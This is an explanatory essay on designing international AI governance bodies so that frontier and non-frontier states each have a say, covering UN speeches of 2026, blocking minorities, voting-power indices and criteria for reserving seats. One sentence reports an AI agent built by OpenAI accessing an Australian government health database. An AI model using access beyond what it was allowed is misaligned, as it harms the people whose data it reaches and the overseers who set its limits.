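# Balancing frontier and non-frontier AI states in international governance design

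## The two groups of states and what each wants

International AI governance is the effort by states to agree on common rules for artificial intelligence (AI) and to set up bodies that apply them. Proposals range from a scientific panel that only writes reports to an agency with inspectors in data centres, and for each one states must decide how much say every member gets. That old question is harder than usual with AI because a few countries develop the most capable systems and almost all the others use them. A *frontier state* is a country whose companies or laboratories develop AI systems at or near the highest level of capability. A *non-frontier state* is a country that uses AI systems developed mainly elsewhere, whether or not it supplies chips, energy, data or markets for them.

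A body that loses either group is in trouble. Rules that frontier states reject do not bind the systems that matter most. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, make this point about a possible standard-setting organisation: its impact depends on states adopting its standards or agreeing to monitoring, and it may matter most that the rules reach the states whose firms are at the frontier. (Several of these researchers worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, the rest mostly at universities.)

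Rules made without non-frontier states lack legitimacy, and states may ignore them. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) argues that AI rules must apply worldwide to work, because incidents cross borders and any gap in coverage invites a race to the bottom on safety.

It is less clear how often excluded states ignore the rules. Ho and colleagues note that many states adopt the Financial Action Task Force's standards against money laundering without being full members, because they think the standards serve them. Exclusion therefore does not always lead to defiance, but it removes one reason to comply when compliance is expensive, and it encourages states to write their own rules. The African Union did so in 2024 with a continental AI strategy that counts environmental damage and risks to African values among its main categories of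 risk, whereas the European Union categorizes risks differently.

The need to act quickly favors a smaller group. Ho and colleagues accept that a few frontier states may have to deal with urgent risks first. They warn that although a club of like-minded countries reaches decisions more easily, it may find it harder to enlist others later. They leave open which procedures could be both legitimate and effective.

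### Who is at the frontier

As of December 2026, two countries clearly qualify as frontier states, the United States and China. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest models open to the public. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, come from China and trail the American ones by some months. This comparison covers only released models, and the leading laboratories hold stronger ones back. President Donald Trump told the UN in September that his country was "leading now over China by a lot", according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). That is a politician's estimate, but a few months may well be a large lead in a field that moves this fast.

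Countries rank differently on other measures. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, cite figures that give China 69.7% of AI patents and the United States 14.2%. They also list Britain and Canada among the places where computing power, data and expertise are concentrated, and describe India as building significant capabilities. It is harder to estimate how many months these countries are behind the leaders, and the line between the two groups is itself open to negotiation.

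### What frontier states ask for

Both groups set out their positions at the United Nations in September 2026, when heads of government addressed the General Assembly. AI came up in 128 of 194 statements, compared with five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

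At that meeting, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, responded that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or constrain it with a new global structure, ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported. He said the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits, but that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States is therefore offering other countries access to AI products while keeping the decisions for itself.

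Part of the reason is security. France, which convened the meeting, argued that AI makes it easier to acquire cyber, biological and chemical expertise that has both peaceful and harmful uses. If that is right, decisions about what a frontier model may do, or who may have it, resemble decisions about weapons, which governments seldom let other governments vote on.

States also worry about secrets, because an inspector who checks a training run may learn how it works. Ho and colleagues expect some states to stay out of high-stakes agreements for fear that inspections would reveal state secrets to adversaries or that other members would cheat undetected. They suggest that information-security rules and automated monitoring could reduce fears about secrets, but note that talks on verification are always fraught and often fail.

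The wish not to be outvoted is more of an inference, because the American statements reject global governance as such and do not discuss voting rules. Still, a state that believes it leads in AI and treats it as a security matter has an obvious reason to avoid a body where it holds one vote among nearly two hundred.

China's position sounded very different. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called AI a shared asset for all humanity and warned against major powers that seek "digital hegemony", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). He asked for more open-source cooperation and for public regulation of technology companies. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), China does not oppose international oversight as long as it stays within the UN framework.

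### What non-frontier states ask for

The most common request was to help write the rules. Mia Mottley, prime minister of Barbados, said a technology that affects every state needs rules every state could help shape. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects her statement and ten others. South Africa asked for an African role in setting the rules, and Türkiye asked for a UN convention on AI. At the Security Council, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, rejected the role of "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". She said developing countries should not simply receive standards they had too little part in making (Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026).

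Non-frontier states also want the technology. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access, and the Congolese prime minister backed a proposed fund for building capacity. The gap they want to close is wide. Okolo and Raji cite figures that place almost half of the world's data centres in the United States and put the share of people who use the internet at 37% in Africa, against 67% worldwide. They also cite a forecast that training a leading model will cost a billion dollars by 2027. Given these figures, a licence to use somebody else's model solves only part of the problem. Ho and colleagues similarly say that, beyond access, states face deeper obstacles in education, infrastructure and local business.

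States also worry about harms they did nothing to cause. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an AI agent built by OpenAI had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia is rich and has a capable government, so this worry is not limited to poor states. Liberia's ambassador urged the Council to build collective defences before a collapse.

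Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, combined these demands at the same meeting. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had been calling on the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the release of more capable models where safety requires it. Dar said that Pakistan took such calls seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." He argued that if a few set the pace while restrictions hold the others back, existing divides will grow and a safety agenda can become a strategy of technological exclusion. Because the risks fall on everyone, he said, the decisions cannot rest with "a handful of companies or capitals" (Geo News, *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*, 2026).

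Dar's warning concerns the hardest conflict between the two groups' demands. Non-frontier states want access to powerful systems, while frontier states want to restrict access to dangerous ones, and a general-purpose model can be both. A state that limits who may run such a model may see the limit as a safeguard, while excluded states see it as a barrier to access, and they may both be right. Pakistan wants to move the decision to a UN forum with universal membership, which the United States had just refused to do.

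### How many states had no part

The complaint about exclusion has a number attached to it. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence took seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN and counted which countries had joined each one. The sample consisted of:

- the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20 (2019)
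- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023) and the Seoul Ministerial Declaration (2024), both from AI safety summits

Of the UN's 193 member states, 118 had joined none of the seven. These included 48 of the 54 states in Africa, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, one of 23 in Eastern Europe, and none of the 29 in the group of Western European and other states.

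The seven members of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) had joined all seven initiatives. This part of the finding is less informative than it seems, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement, so no other country, including China, could have joined all seven. The count also leaves out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two 2024 General Assembly resolutions, and it does not credit countries for initiatives they joined only through the European Union or the African Union.

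None of this makes the figure of 118 less serious, since a state scored zero only if it was absent from the broad initiatives as well as the narrow ones. The figure is two years old, and the UN has since held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva. But *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, still counted over 100 countries without a meaningful voice, even after India and the African Union had helped shape that year's Paris AI summit.

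The number is also relevant to frontier states' fears. In a body of 193 members with one vote each, 97 votes make a majority. If the 118 voted together, they could pass any proposal that needed only a majority, even if every state that had previously taken part in AI governance opposed it.

### Vetoes, blocking minorities and consensus

"Veto" can mean several things, and who holds power in a body depends on which meaning applies. For example, the owners of a building with ten flats, two on the top floor and eight below, might vote on repairs.

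A rule that requires unanimous agreement gives each state a *single-state veto*, the power to stop a decision that all the others support.

Now suppose nine votes are enough to pass a proposal. No owner can block it alone, but the two on the top floor can if they both vote no. They have a *group veto*, which is the power of one group of states to stop a decision when all its members vote against it. Any other two owners could also block the proposal, whether or not they have anything in common. A set of states large enough to keep a proposal from reaching the required number of votes is a *blocking minority*.

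If the requirement is lowered to seven votes, it takes four owners to block a decision. The top-floor owners can then no longer block one as a group, but the eight owners below still can, with votes to spare.

Under *consensus*, members don't vote. The chair reads out the proposal, asks whether anyone formally objects, and declares it adopted if nobody does. One objection blocks it, so every member has something close to a single-state veto, but has to use it openly in front of the others. A state that dislikes a proposal but wants to avoid a quarrel can stay silent and let it pass.

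### Neither group is united

A group veto is only as useful as the group's ability to vote together, and in September neither group showed much sign that it could.

The United States and China compete for the lead in AI and disagree about whether global rules should exist, though they have reached a narrow deal on AI incidents. China is probably open to the UN partly because its companies give many of their models away, and a forum where most members want cheap access suits China better than the United States. Some American companies also disagree with their own government. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the Security Council for common international standards at the meeting where Kratsios argued against new global structures.

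Non-frontier states are even more divided. Nigeria's vice-president told the General Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia", and Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate AI in advance, which puts Argentina closer to the US position than to Turkey's. India stressed each nation's right to shape its own AI ecosystem. Finland and Norway, by contrast, launched a call for testing before deployment, independent evaluation and work towards an international institution. The call has the support of 22 leaders, according to a Norwegian government count cited by Jahangir and Hendrix.

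Non-frontier states also differ in what they can withhold. The chip supply chain runs through a small number of countries, and Ho and colleagues cite Japan and the Netherlands joining US controls that keep certain AI chips and chip-making equipment from China. Japan is a non-frontier state by the definition above, yet it can slow a frontier state down. It had also joined all seven initiatives in the UN count. The Democratic Republic of Congo and South Africa have minerals, which both mentioned in their speeches about AI. Barbados mostly buys services, so its influence comes from its vote and its arguments.

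Non-frontier states as different as Japan, Argentina, Türkiye and Barbados will seldom vote together, so their group veto may be weaker in practice than it looks. The two frontier states, the United States and China, have the same difficulty. If they could block a proposal only together, the United States would have no protection against one that China supports. In September, China supported the kind of UN oversight that the United States rejected in New York.

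## How to test whether a voting rule gives one side a veto

The frontier states may seldom agree with each other, but a voting rule usually outlasts the quarrels of the year in which states adopt it. Whoever drafts the rule therefore has to know what each group could do with it if its members did vote together. Finding out takes only subtraction:

1. List the members and the votes each one holds.
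2. Find the *quota*, the number of votes a proposal needs to pass.
3. Cross out one state, or a whole group, and add up the votes of everyone left. If they fall short of the quota, the state or group you crossed out has a veto.

A *coalition* is any set of members that vote the same way. If T is the total number of votes, w(C) the votes that coalition C holds and q the quota, then C can block a proposal when

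T − w(C) < q

### A council of twenty

For example, a council might have four frontier states and 16 non-frontier states, each with one vote, and require 11 votes to pass a proposal. Removing the frontier states' votes leaves 16, so the non-frontier states can pass any proposal on their own and the frontier states can't block it. Removing the non-frontier states' votes leaves only four, so the non-frontier states have a group veto.

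At a quota of 14, the smallest blocking minority has seven members, so the frontier states need three allies to stop a proposal. The sixteen non-frontier states can still pass decisions alone, even if two of them defect.

With a quota of 17 in a council of 20, the four frontier states can block a decision by themselves. But so can any other four members, and only one of the 4,845 possible sets of four consists of the frontier states. Raising the quota to reassure the frontier states therefore also lets any four members block a decision over an unrelated grievance.

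A more precise way to protect the frontier states is to keep the quota at 11 and also require at least three of the four to vote in favor. A coalition can then block a proposal by preventing either requirement from being met. Any two frontier states can block, because only two would be left to vote in favor, but no frontier state can block alone. The sixteen non-frontier states can also block together, since the frontier states have only four of the 11 votes needed.

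| Votes needed | Smallest blocking minority | Can the 4 frontier states block alone? | Can the 16 others pass a decision alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | any 10 states | No, they need six allies | Yes |
| 14 | any 7 states | No, they need three allies | Yes |
| 17 | any 4 states | Yes | No, they need one frontier state |
| 11, including 3 of the 4 frontier states | 2 frontier states (otherwise any 10 states) | Yes | No, they need three frontier states |

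The UN Security Council has a harsher version of the rule in the last row. A resolution there needs nine of fifteen votes and no permanent member against it, so each of the five permanent members has a single-state veto. The ten elected members also have a group veto, since any seven of them can stop a resolution by leaving only eight votes. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), which its author calls a rough research note, small countries insisted on the high number so that the permanent members would need the votes of several elected members.

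### Why one united group can always block

At least one group has a veto in every row of the table, and no cleverer choice of numbers would change that.

Suppose every member belongs to one of two groups and each group votes as one. If the frontier states can't block a decision, the non-frontier states have enough votes to reach the quota and can pass decisions alone. Likewise, if the non-frontier states can't block, the frontier states can pass decisions alone. So for neither group to have a veto, each must be able to pass decisions without the other.

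If the frontier states and the non-frontier states could each pass decisions alone, the body could adopt contradictory rules. The frontier states could vote to ban the release of a certain kind of model without a licence, and the non-frontier states could then vote to let anyone release it. Both decisions would be valid. To prevent this, the body needs a voting rule under which two groups with no members in common can never both win. Under such a rule, if each side votes as a bloc, at least one side can always block the other.

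Theorists describe a voting rule as a *simple game*, which is a list of the coalitions that win, where a winning coalition still wins if more members join it. A game is *proper* if the members outside a winning coalition can never form another winning coalition. The usual reason for wanting a proper game, cited in *On the Complexity of the Decisive Problem in Simple, Regular and Weighted Games* (Polyméris and Riquelme, 2013), is that separate winning coalitions could make contradictory decisions. *The topology of simple games* (Valentiner and Volić, 2025) points out that any quota above half of the votes gives a proper game. This is because two separate coalitions can't both hold more than half. For a more complicated rule, a drafter can list the smallest winning coalitions and check that every two of them share a member. The rule that requires three of the four frontier states passes this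 test, since any two groups of three out of four overlap.

(Valentiner and Volić call a coalition "blocking" only if it can stop decisions but not pass them. The test above also counts coalitions that can do both, because a group that can pass anything alone can obviously refuse to.)

Valentiner and Volić treat members who always vote alike as a single voter. If the frontier and non-frontier states each vote as a united group, the council of 20 therefore has only two voters. Apart from a rule under which nothing ever passes, only three proper rules are possible for two voters: the frontier states decide alone, the non-frontier states decide alone, or both must agree. So a united group lacks a veto only if the other group can decide alone. At quotas of 11 and 14, the 16 non-frontier states decide alone. At a quota of 17, or with the three-of-four requirement, each group can block the other.

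The opposite problem is deadlock, where neither a coalition nor the members outside it can win. Theorists call a game *strong* if this can't happen, meaning that whenever a coalition is too small to win, the members outside it do win. *The Complexity of Testing Properties of Simple Games* (2008) describes an improper game as having too many winning coalitions and a game that isn't strong as having too few. Polyméris and Riquelme think a game should ideally be both proper and strong. That is reasonable where majorities shift from one issue to the next, but with two fixed and united groups it means that the same side wins every vote, and the losing side would have little reason to stay.

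### What the result leaves open

The proof is not an argument against abolishing single-state vetoes. When every member has one vote, a single state has a veto only if the quota equals the whole membership. The three-of-four rule protects a small group without giving each member its own veto.

The proof also requires exactly two groups. Suppose the sixteen non-frontier states split into two camps of eight, perhaps one that wants strict safety rules and another that wants cheap access to models. The rule is proper with a quota of 11, but any two of the three groups can pass a decision (4 + 8 = 12 and 8 + 8 = 16), so no group has a veto.

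*Bounds for the Nakamura number* (2017) shows that in a body without single-state vetoes, two winning coalitions can have no members in common only if the rule is improper. Three winning coalitions with no member common to all three are ordinary, and they occur under plain majority voting. The drawback is some instability. If the three groups rank three policies differently, majorities may prefer the first policy to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Even so, a body in which coalitions shift may be easier for members to accept than one with a permanent loser. The speeches at the UN in September suggest that non-frontier states are divided enough for coalitions to shift, although a treaty cannot require that division.

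Different groups can hold the veto on different questions. The proof applies to one kind of decision at a time, so frontier states could have a veto over inspections of training runs while non-frontier states control a fund for computing power. Many organisations already vary the quota by type of decision. Forethought notes that the World Health Organization decides ordinary matters by simple majority but requires two thirds to amend its rules, set its budget or appoint its director-general. A veto can also expire after a fixed time, so that it delays a decision without blocking it permanently.

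The proof has one more, less obvious gap. It assumes that members choose what to put to the vote, so that each group could propose the opposite of what the other proposes. At the World Trade Organization, the ruling in a dispute takes effect unless every member objects, including the one that won. On paper this is a very improper rule, because one member is enough to carry the ruling. It still produces no contradictions, because members vote on a single ruling and can't write another. Neither of two united groups could block it. Much of the power moves to the people who write the ruling, which gives states good reason to fight over who those people are.

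### Measuring power short of a veto

The blocking test shows only whether a veto exists. A state without a veto may still have considerable influence, and states with equal vetoes may differ in what they can get done. The usual measure of this influence is the *Banzhaf index*, named after John Banzhaf, though Lionel Penrose devised it in 1946.

The calculation starts with a list of every winning coalition. A member holds a decisive position in a coalition if its departure would turn that coalition into a losing one. A member's index is its share of all the decisive positions across those coalitions.

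Suppose five members hold 52, 12, 12, 12 and 12 votes, a total of 100. If a proposal needs a simple majority of 51, the largest member can pass it alone, and the other four cannot pass it even with their combined 48 votes. The largest member is decisive in all 16 winning coalitions, and no other member is decisive in any. The largest member's index is therefore 100%, although it has only 52% of the votes.

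If the quota rises to two thirds, or 67 votes, the largest member needs at least two small ones, because 52 + 12 is only 64. There are eleven winning coalitions: six with two small members, four with three, and one with all four. The largest member is decisive in all eleven. A small member is decisive only in the six coalitions with exactly two small members, because the larger coalitions can win without it. Those six give the small members twelve decisive positions in total. The largest member therefore has 11 of the 23 decisive positions, or 48%, and each small member has three, or 13%.

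| Votes needed, of 100 | Small members the largest one needs | Largest member's index | Each small member's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | none | 100% | 0% |
| 67 | two | 11 of 23 (48%) | 3 of 23 (13%) |
| 80 | three | 5 of 17 (29%) | 3 of 17 (18%) |
| 100 | four | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |

The largest member has a veto in all four rows, because the other members have at most 48 votes between them. Even so, its index falls by four fifths as the quota rises. It can still block proposals, but it loses the power to pass its own. That loss matters more to a state that wants the body to act than to one that wants to be left alone.

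The index also shows how much power the three-of-four rule shifts. In the council of 20, with plain majority voting, every state has an index of 5%, so the four frontier states have a combined 20%. If three of the four must agree, each frontier state's index rises to about 12.8% and each other state's falls to about 3%. The frontier states together then hold slightly more than half of the decisive positions. This is a large shift for a rule that looks like a small safeguard, and non-frontier states would be right to ask for something in return.

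The index behind these figures counts all winning coalitions equally, as if each state tossed a coin before voting. Real states have allies and rivals, so a coalition of the United States, China and nine small countries is less likely than one of eleven neighbors. The index is useful for comparing rules before anyone knows what the votes will be about, but it is a poor way to predict who will win a particular vote.

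With unequal votes, a drafter can also limit vetoes by requiring a minimum number of members to oppose a proposal before it fails. In the Council of the European Union, a proposal normally needs the support of 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the population. The population rule alone would let the three largest members block a proposal together, but Forethought explains that the treaty prevents this by requiring at least four members to vote against. Suppose the five-member body above needed 67 votes to pass a proposal, but also required at least two members to oppose it before it could fail. The largest member could then no longer block alone, so the four small members could pass decisions against it, as one would expect from the proof.

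### What a high quota costs

In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes (2014) analyze the choice of quota as a trade-off between the difficulty of reaching a decision at all and the risk of exploitation, where the winning side passes decisions that benefit it at the expense of the losing side.

If a decision requires unanimity, no state has to accept anything that makes it worse off, but a good decision can easily fail. For example, 19 members might each gain one unit from a decision while the twentieth loses two. The group would be 17 units better off, but the twentieth member will refuse unless the others compensate it, and compensation takes time to negotiate. A member that would gain may also refuse, to see what the others will offer for its consent.

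A single state with a veto can also use it to bargain over other things. Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, describe how Turkey blocked NATO's planning over Libya in 2011, which it could do because NATO decisions required every member's acceptance. Turkey wanted NATO to control the campaign, partly to restrain France, while France wanted a smaller coalition to keep political leadership.

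Under majority voting, nobody has to pay holdouts, because the majority can outvote them. But the majority can also pass proposals that harm the minority more than they benefit the majority. Suppose a decision gives each of the sixteen non-frontier states one unit and leaves each of the four frontier states five units worse off. The council as a whole loses four units, yet the proposal passes with 16 votes when it needs only 11. Posner and Sykes place supermajority rules between majority voting and unanimity. As the quota rises, decisions become harder to reach, but exploitation becomes rarer because fewer states can be outvoted.

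Raising the quota gradually increases an individual state's power to block decisions, but a fixed group gains a veto at a specific threshold. Between 11 and 16 votes, each one-vote increase in the quota reduces by one the number of allies the frontier states need to block a decision. At 17 they need none, so further increases make every decision harder to pass without giving them more protection as a group.

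A failed proposal also affects states differently. The status quo continues, so a state that likes the status quo loses nothing. The United States wants no new global structure for AI, so a veto would give it most of what it asked for. Barbados and Bangladesh want shared rules, training and affordable access, which require proposals to pass. Two groups with identical vetoes may therefore be in very unequal positions.

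Posner and Sykes predict that similar states will accept lower quotas, because they expect to want the same things, and that organisations with both rich and poor members will choose higher ones. An AI body with frontier and non-frontier members would be very mixed. If they are right, its negotiators will tend to choose high quotas and mutual vetoes, even though AI risks may need quick decisions. Posner and Sykes find all the major existing systems unsatisfactory, and blame the difficulty of the design problem more than the selfishness of great powers. They propose quadratic voting, in which a member can cast extra votes on the issues it cares about most, at a price that rises with the square of the number of votes. They concede that it may be too unusual for anyone to adopt soon.

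### What existing organisations chose

The best data on which voting rules states choose come from Blake and Payton, who studied the 334 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005 and found clear information on voting rules for 266. Of those, by Forethought's rounding, about 45% use some form of majority voting with equal votes, 35% use unanimity and 20% use weighted voting.

In Blake and Payton's statistical model, an ordinary organisation with about five founders has roughly an even chance of choosing unanimity. That chance falls to about one in four with 15 founders and close to zero with more than 40, when the chance of majority voting exceeds 90%. Organisations that deal with international security are 48 percentage points more likely to require unanimity, while those that lend or invest money are 76 points more likely to use weighted votes. Having a major power among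 the founders makes weighted voting another eight points more likely.

A worldwide AI body would fit several of these descriptions. It would have well over 40 members, which points to majority voting, but at least some of its work would concern security, which points to unanimity. If the United States or China helped found it, that would point to weighted votes. The data therefore don't support a single prediction for AI. Perhaps the more useful lesson is that states seldom put all of these functions under one rule.

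The data can show how often each state has its own veto, but not how often a small group could block by voting together. Blake and Payton classify every quota short of unanimity as "majoritarian" if votes are equal. The council of 20 would be in that category whether its quota was 11 votes or 17, although the frontier states would have a group veto only at 17. Blake and Payton also record only one rule for each organisation, the one its highest body applied to ordinary business when the organisation began.

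### Bargaining and abstentions

International organisations settle much of their business without a vote. Gould (2016) coded the decision rules of 219 organisations and found a widespread and abrupt increase in the use of consensus, which she interprets as a move toward greater opacity. Blake and Payton's data have no separate category for consensus.

Blake and Payton argue that formal quotas matter even when members decide by consensus, and they have decent evidence. Members who negotiate a consensus usually know how a vote would go, and a state that would lose has little to gain by forcing one. At the Inter-American Development Bank, which makes most decisions by consensus, sponsors have withdrawn loan proposals that lacked the support to win a formal vote. The blocking test is therefore still useful, because it shows who would win if talks broke down.

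Counting votes doesn't show what it would take to change one. Eldar's *Vote-Trading in International Institutions* describes deals between wealthy and poor countries over matters such as trade, the use of force and the election of judges. Poor countries have more reason to sell their votes, because the same payment is worth more to them. In the council of 20, with a quota of 11 votes, four rich frontier states would have to win over six others to block a proposal and seven to pass one. With a quota of 14, they would need three to block and ten to pass. If frontier states can offer computing power or access to models, they may be able to win three votes without giving up much, which would make their lack of a formal group veto at that quota less of a handicap than it appears.

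Abstentions can change the result in either direction, depending on how the drafters define the quota. If a proposal needs the votes of 14 of the 20 members, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, so seven abstentions can defeat a proposal that nobody opposes. If it needs two thirds of the votes *cast*, abstentions reduce the number of yes votes needed. With all 20 voting, the four frontier states lose 16 to four. If eight non-frontier states abstain, the proposal still passes, by eight votes to four. If a ninth abstains, it gets only seven of eleven votes, which is less than two thirds. The four frontier states have then blocked it, even though no other state voted against it.

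## Choosing the frontier states and reserving seats for them

The example council of twenty had four frontier states by assumption. A real treaty needs a rule for deciding which countries qualify. It may then give them *designated seats*, which are council seats reserved for states that meet a set criterion, so they don't have to win an open election. The choice of criterion affects the frontier states' veto power, because the number of these seats determines what they can block.

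### Five criteria and nine countries

Drafters could define a frontier state by:

- computing power: the country has, say, a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity
- training: a developer in the country has trained a model with more than, say, 10^25 arithmetic operations
- measured capability: a developer in the country has released a model less than a year behind the best one
- chip production: the country controls a step that others can't easily replace
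- a fixed list: the treaty names the countries, or borrows a list such as the five permanent members of the UN Security Council

The table applies these criteria to nine countries as of December 2026. Developers rarely publish how much computing power they use, so many entries are rough judgments.

| Country | A tenth of AI computing power | A model above 10^25 operations | A released model under a year behind | A key step in chip production | Permanent UN seat |
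|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China | Probably | Yes | Yes | Only if minerals count | Yes |
| United Kingdom | No | Only if Google's London laboratory counts | Only if Google's London laboratory counts | No | Yes |
| France | No | Probably | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Russia | No | Unlikely | Unlikely | No | Yes |
| Japan | No | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes | No |
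| South Korea | No | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Netherlands | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| India | No | Unlikely | Unlikely | No | No |

Only the United States qualifies in every column. China's weakest point is hardware. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the research group's findings on AI trends, puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. One site doesn't show a country's total capacity, but a high enough computing threshold could leave the United States as the only frontier state, and China would be very unlikely to join on those terms.

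The result also depends on how the treaty measures computing power. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so two reasonable measures can soon give different shares. The treaty also has to say whether a data centre that an American company owns in the Gulf counts towards the United States' share or the host country's.

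The chip criterion brings in a different set of countries. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips need, and Japan supplies materials and equipment. China qualifies only if raw minerals count, in which case the Democratic Republic of Congo has a claim too. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States.

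Taiwan has the strongest claim, because TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips there. But Taiwan isn't a UN member, and China regards it as part of its own territory. A treaty with this criterion would have to either seat Taiwan and probably lose China, or leave Taiwan out even though it fits the criterion best.

The right criterion depends on what the body does. An agency that inspects leading laboratories needs the consent of the countries where those laboratories operate, which favours choosing states by measured capability. One that controls the supply of chips needs the Netherlands more than it needs France. Governments will also adapt to whatever the treaty measures. If frontier status brings only a seat, they will exaggerate their AI programmes, and if it brings inspections and higher fees, some will play them down.

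### Why the criteria age

A threshold starts going out of date as soon as states agree on it. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and under $6,000 in two.

Other estimates vary a lot. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites Cottier and colleagues, who found that prices may fall 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year depending on the level of performance, and Erol and colleagues, who found 24.5-fold on one mathematics test but only about 3-fold on another. Drafters can therefore expect a fixed threshold to become too low, but they can't easily schedule increases to it in advance.

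These figures are for using a model, and developing a new one at the frontier costs far more. It therefore matters whether the treaty counts countries that host a capable model or only those that developed one. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. If hosting a model above a fixed score were enough to qualify, nearly every country would become a frontier state within about a year, because someone there could run such a model on a consumer computer.

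Training thresholds can also leave out countries that belong in the group. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company trained most of its 2026 models with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates had typically been too high. A treaty with a 10^26 threshold could have missed some of the world's best models, while outsiders who relied on those estimates would have thought it covered them. The United States has enough developers to qualify anyway, but a country with only one might not.

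Ranking countries avoids the problem of a fixed line, since only five countries can be in the top five however cheap AI becomes, but someone has to do the ranking. In November 2026, the top two models on Epoch AI's capabilities index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were both American. Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method that same month. Researchers often make such changes, but if council seats depended on the index, a country could lose its seat because of one. The index also can't rank a model that its developer keeps secret.

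A fixed list of states doesn't drift, but it becomes outdated as the world changes. The founding statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reserved two board seats for producers of nuclear raw materials, which Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal were to take turns holding. Czechoslovakia no longer exists, and the category disappeared from the statute decades ago. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) tells the history of the board from the agency's archives.

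### Seats for the most advanced on the nuclear agency's board

The IAEA promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its Board of Governors is probably the best-known precedent for reserving seats by technical advancement, and it has 35 members. The IAEA's statute fills the seats in three steps:

1. The outgoing board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, including the production of raw materials.
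2. The statute divides the world into eight areas. If none of the ten is in an area, the board adds that area's most advanced member.
3. The General Conference, in which every member state has one vote, elects 22 more for two-year terms, with a set number from each area.

In practice the first two steps produce 13 members. The conference elected 11 states in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Removing those 22 from the 2025–26 board leaves Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Japan, the Netherlands, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Australia, Brazil and South Africa appear to hold the regional places, because no other country on the list is in their areas.

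Each board member has one vote. Approving the budget takes two thirds of the votes cast, and Forethought notes that electing the director-general does too. If all 35 members vote, two thirds is 24. The 22 elected members are too few to reach that, so the 13 designated members can block either decision if they vote together. Other decisions, including reporting a state to the UN Security Council for breaking its nuclear obligations, need only 18 votes, so the elected members can pass them alone.

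The regional places matter a great deal because the ten most advanced states can't block a two-thirds vote on their own. The other 25 members would be enough to pass it. To block it, the ten need at least two of the three regional leaders, or two elected members, to vote with them.

The balance used to favor the designated states much more. The table uses today's voting rules throughout and assumes that every member votes.

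| Board | Seats | Designated | Elected | Can the designated states pass an ordinary decision alone? | Can they block a two-thirds vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 23 | 13 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| 1963 | 25 | 13 | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| 1973 | 34 | 12 | 22 | No | Yes, with no vote to spare |
| Since 1984 | 35 | 13 | 22 | No | Yes, with one to spare |
| 1999 amendment, not in force | 43 | 18 | 25 | No | Yes, with three to spare |

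The designated states lost their majority in 1973 but have always kept enough seats to block a two-thirds vote, which may be deliberate. When Spain proposed a board of 44 in 1985, Belgium supported the plan partly because it kept what diplomats called the "blocking third". Belgium argued that no reform had any chance without it.

### Who decides which states are advanced

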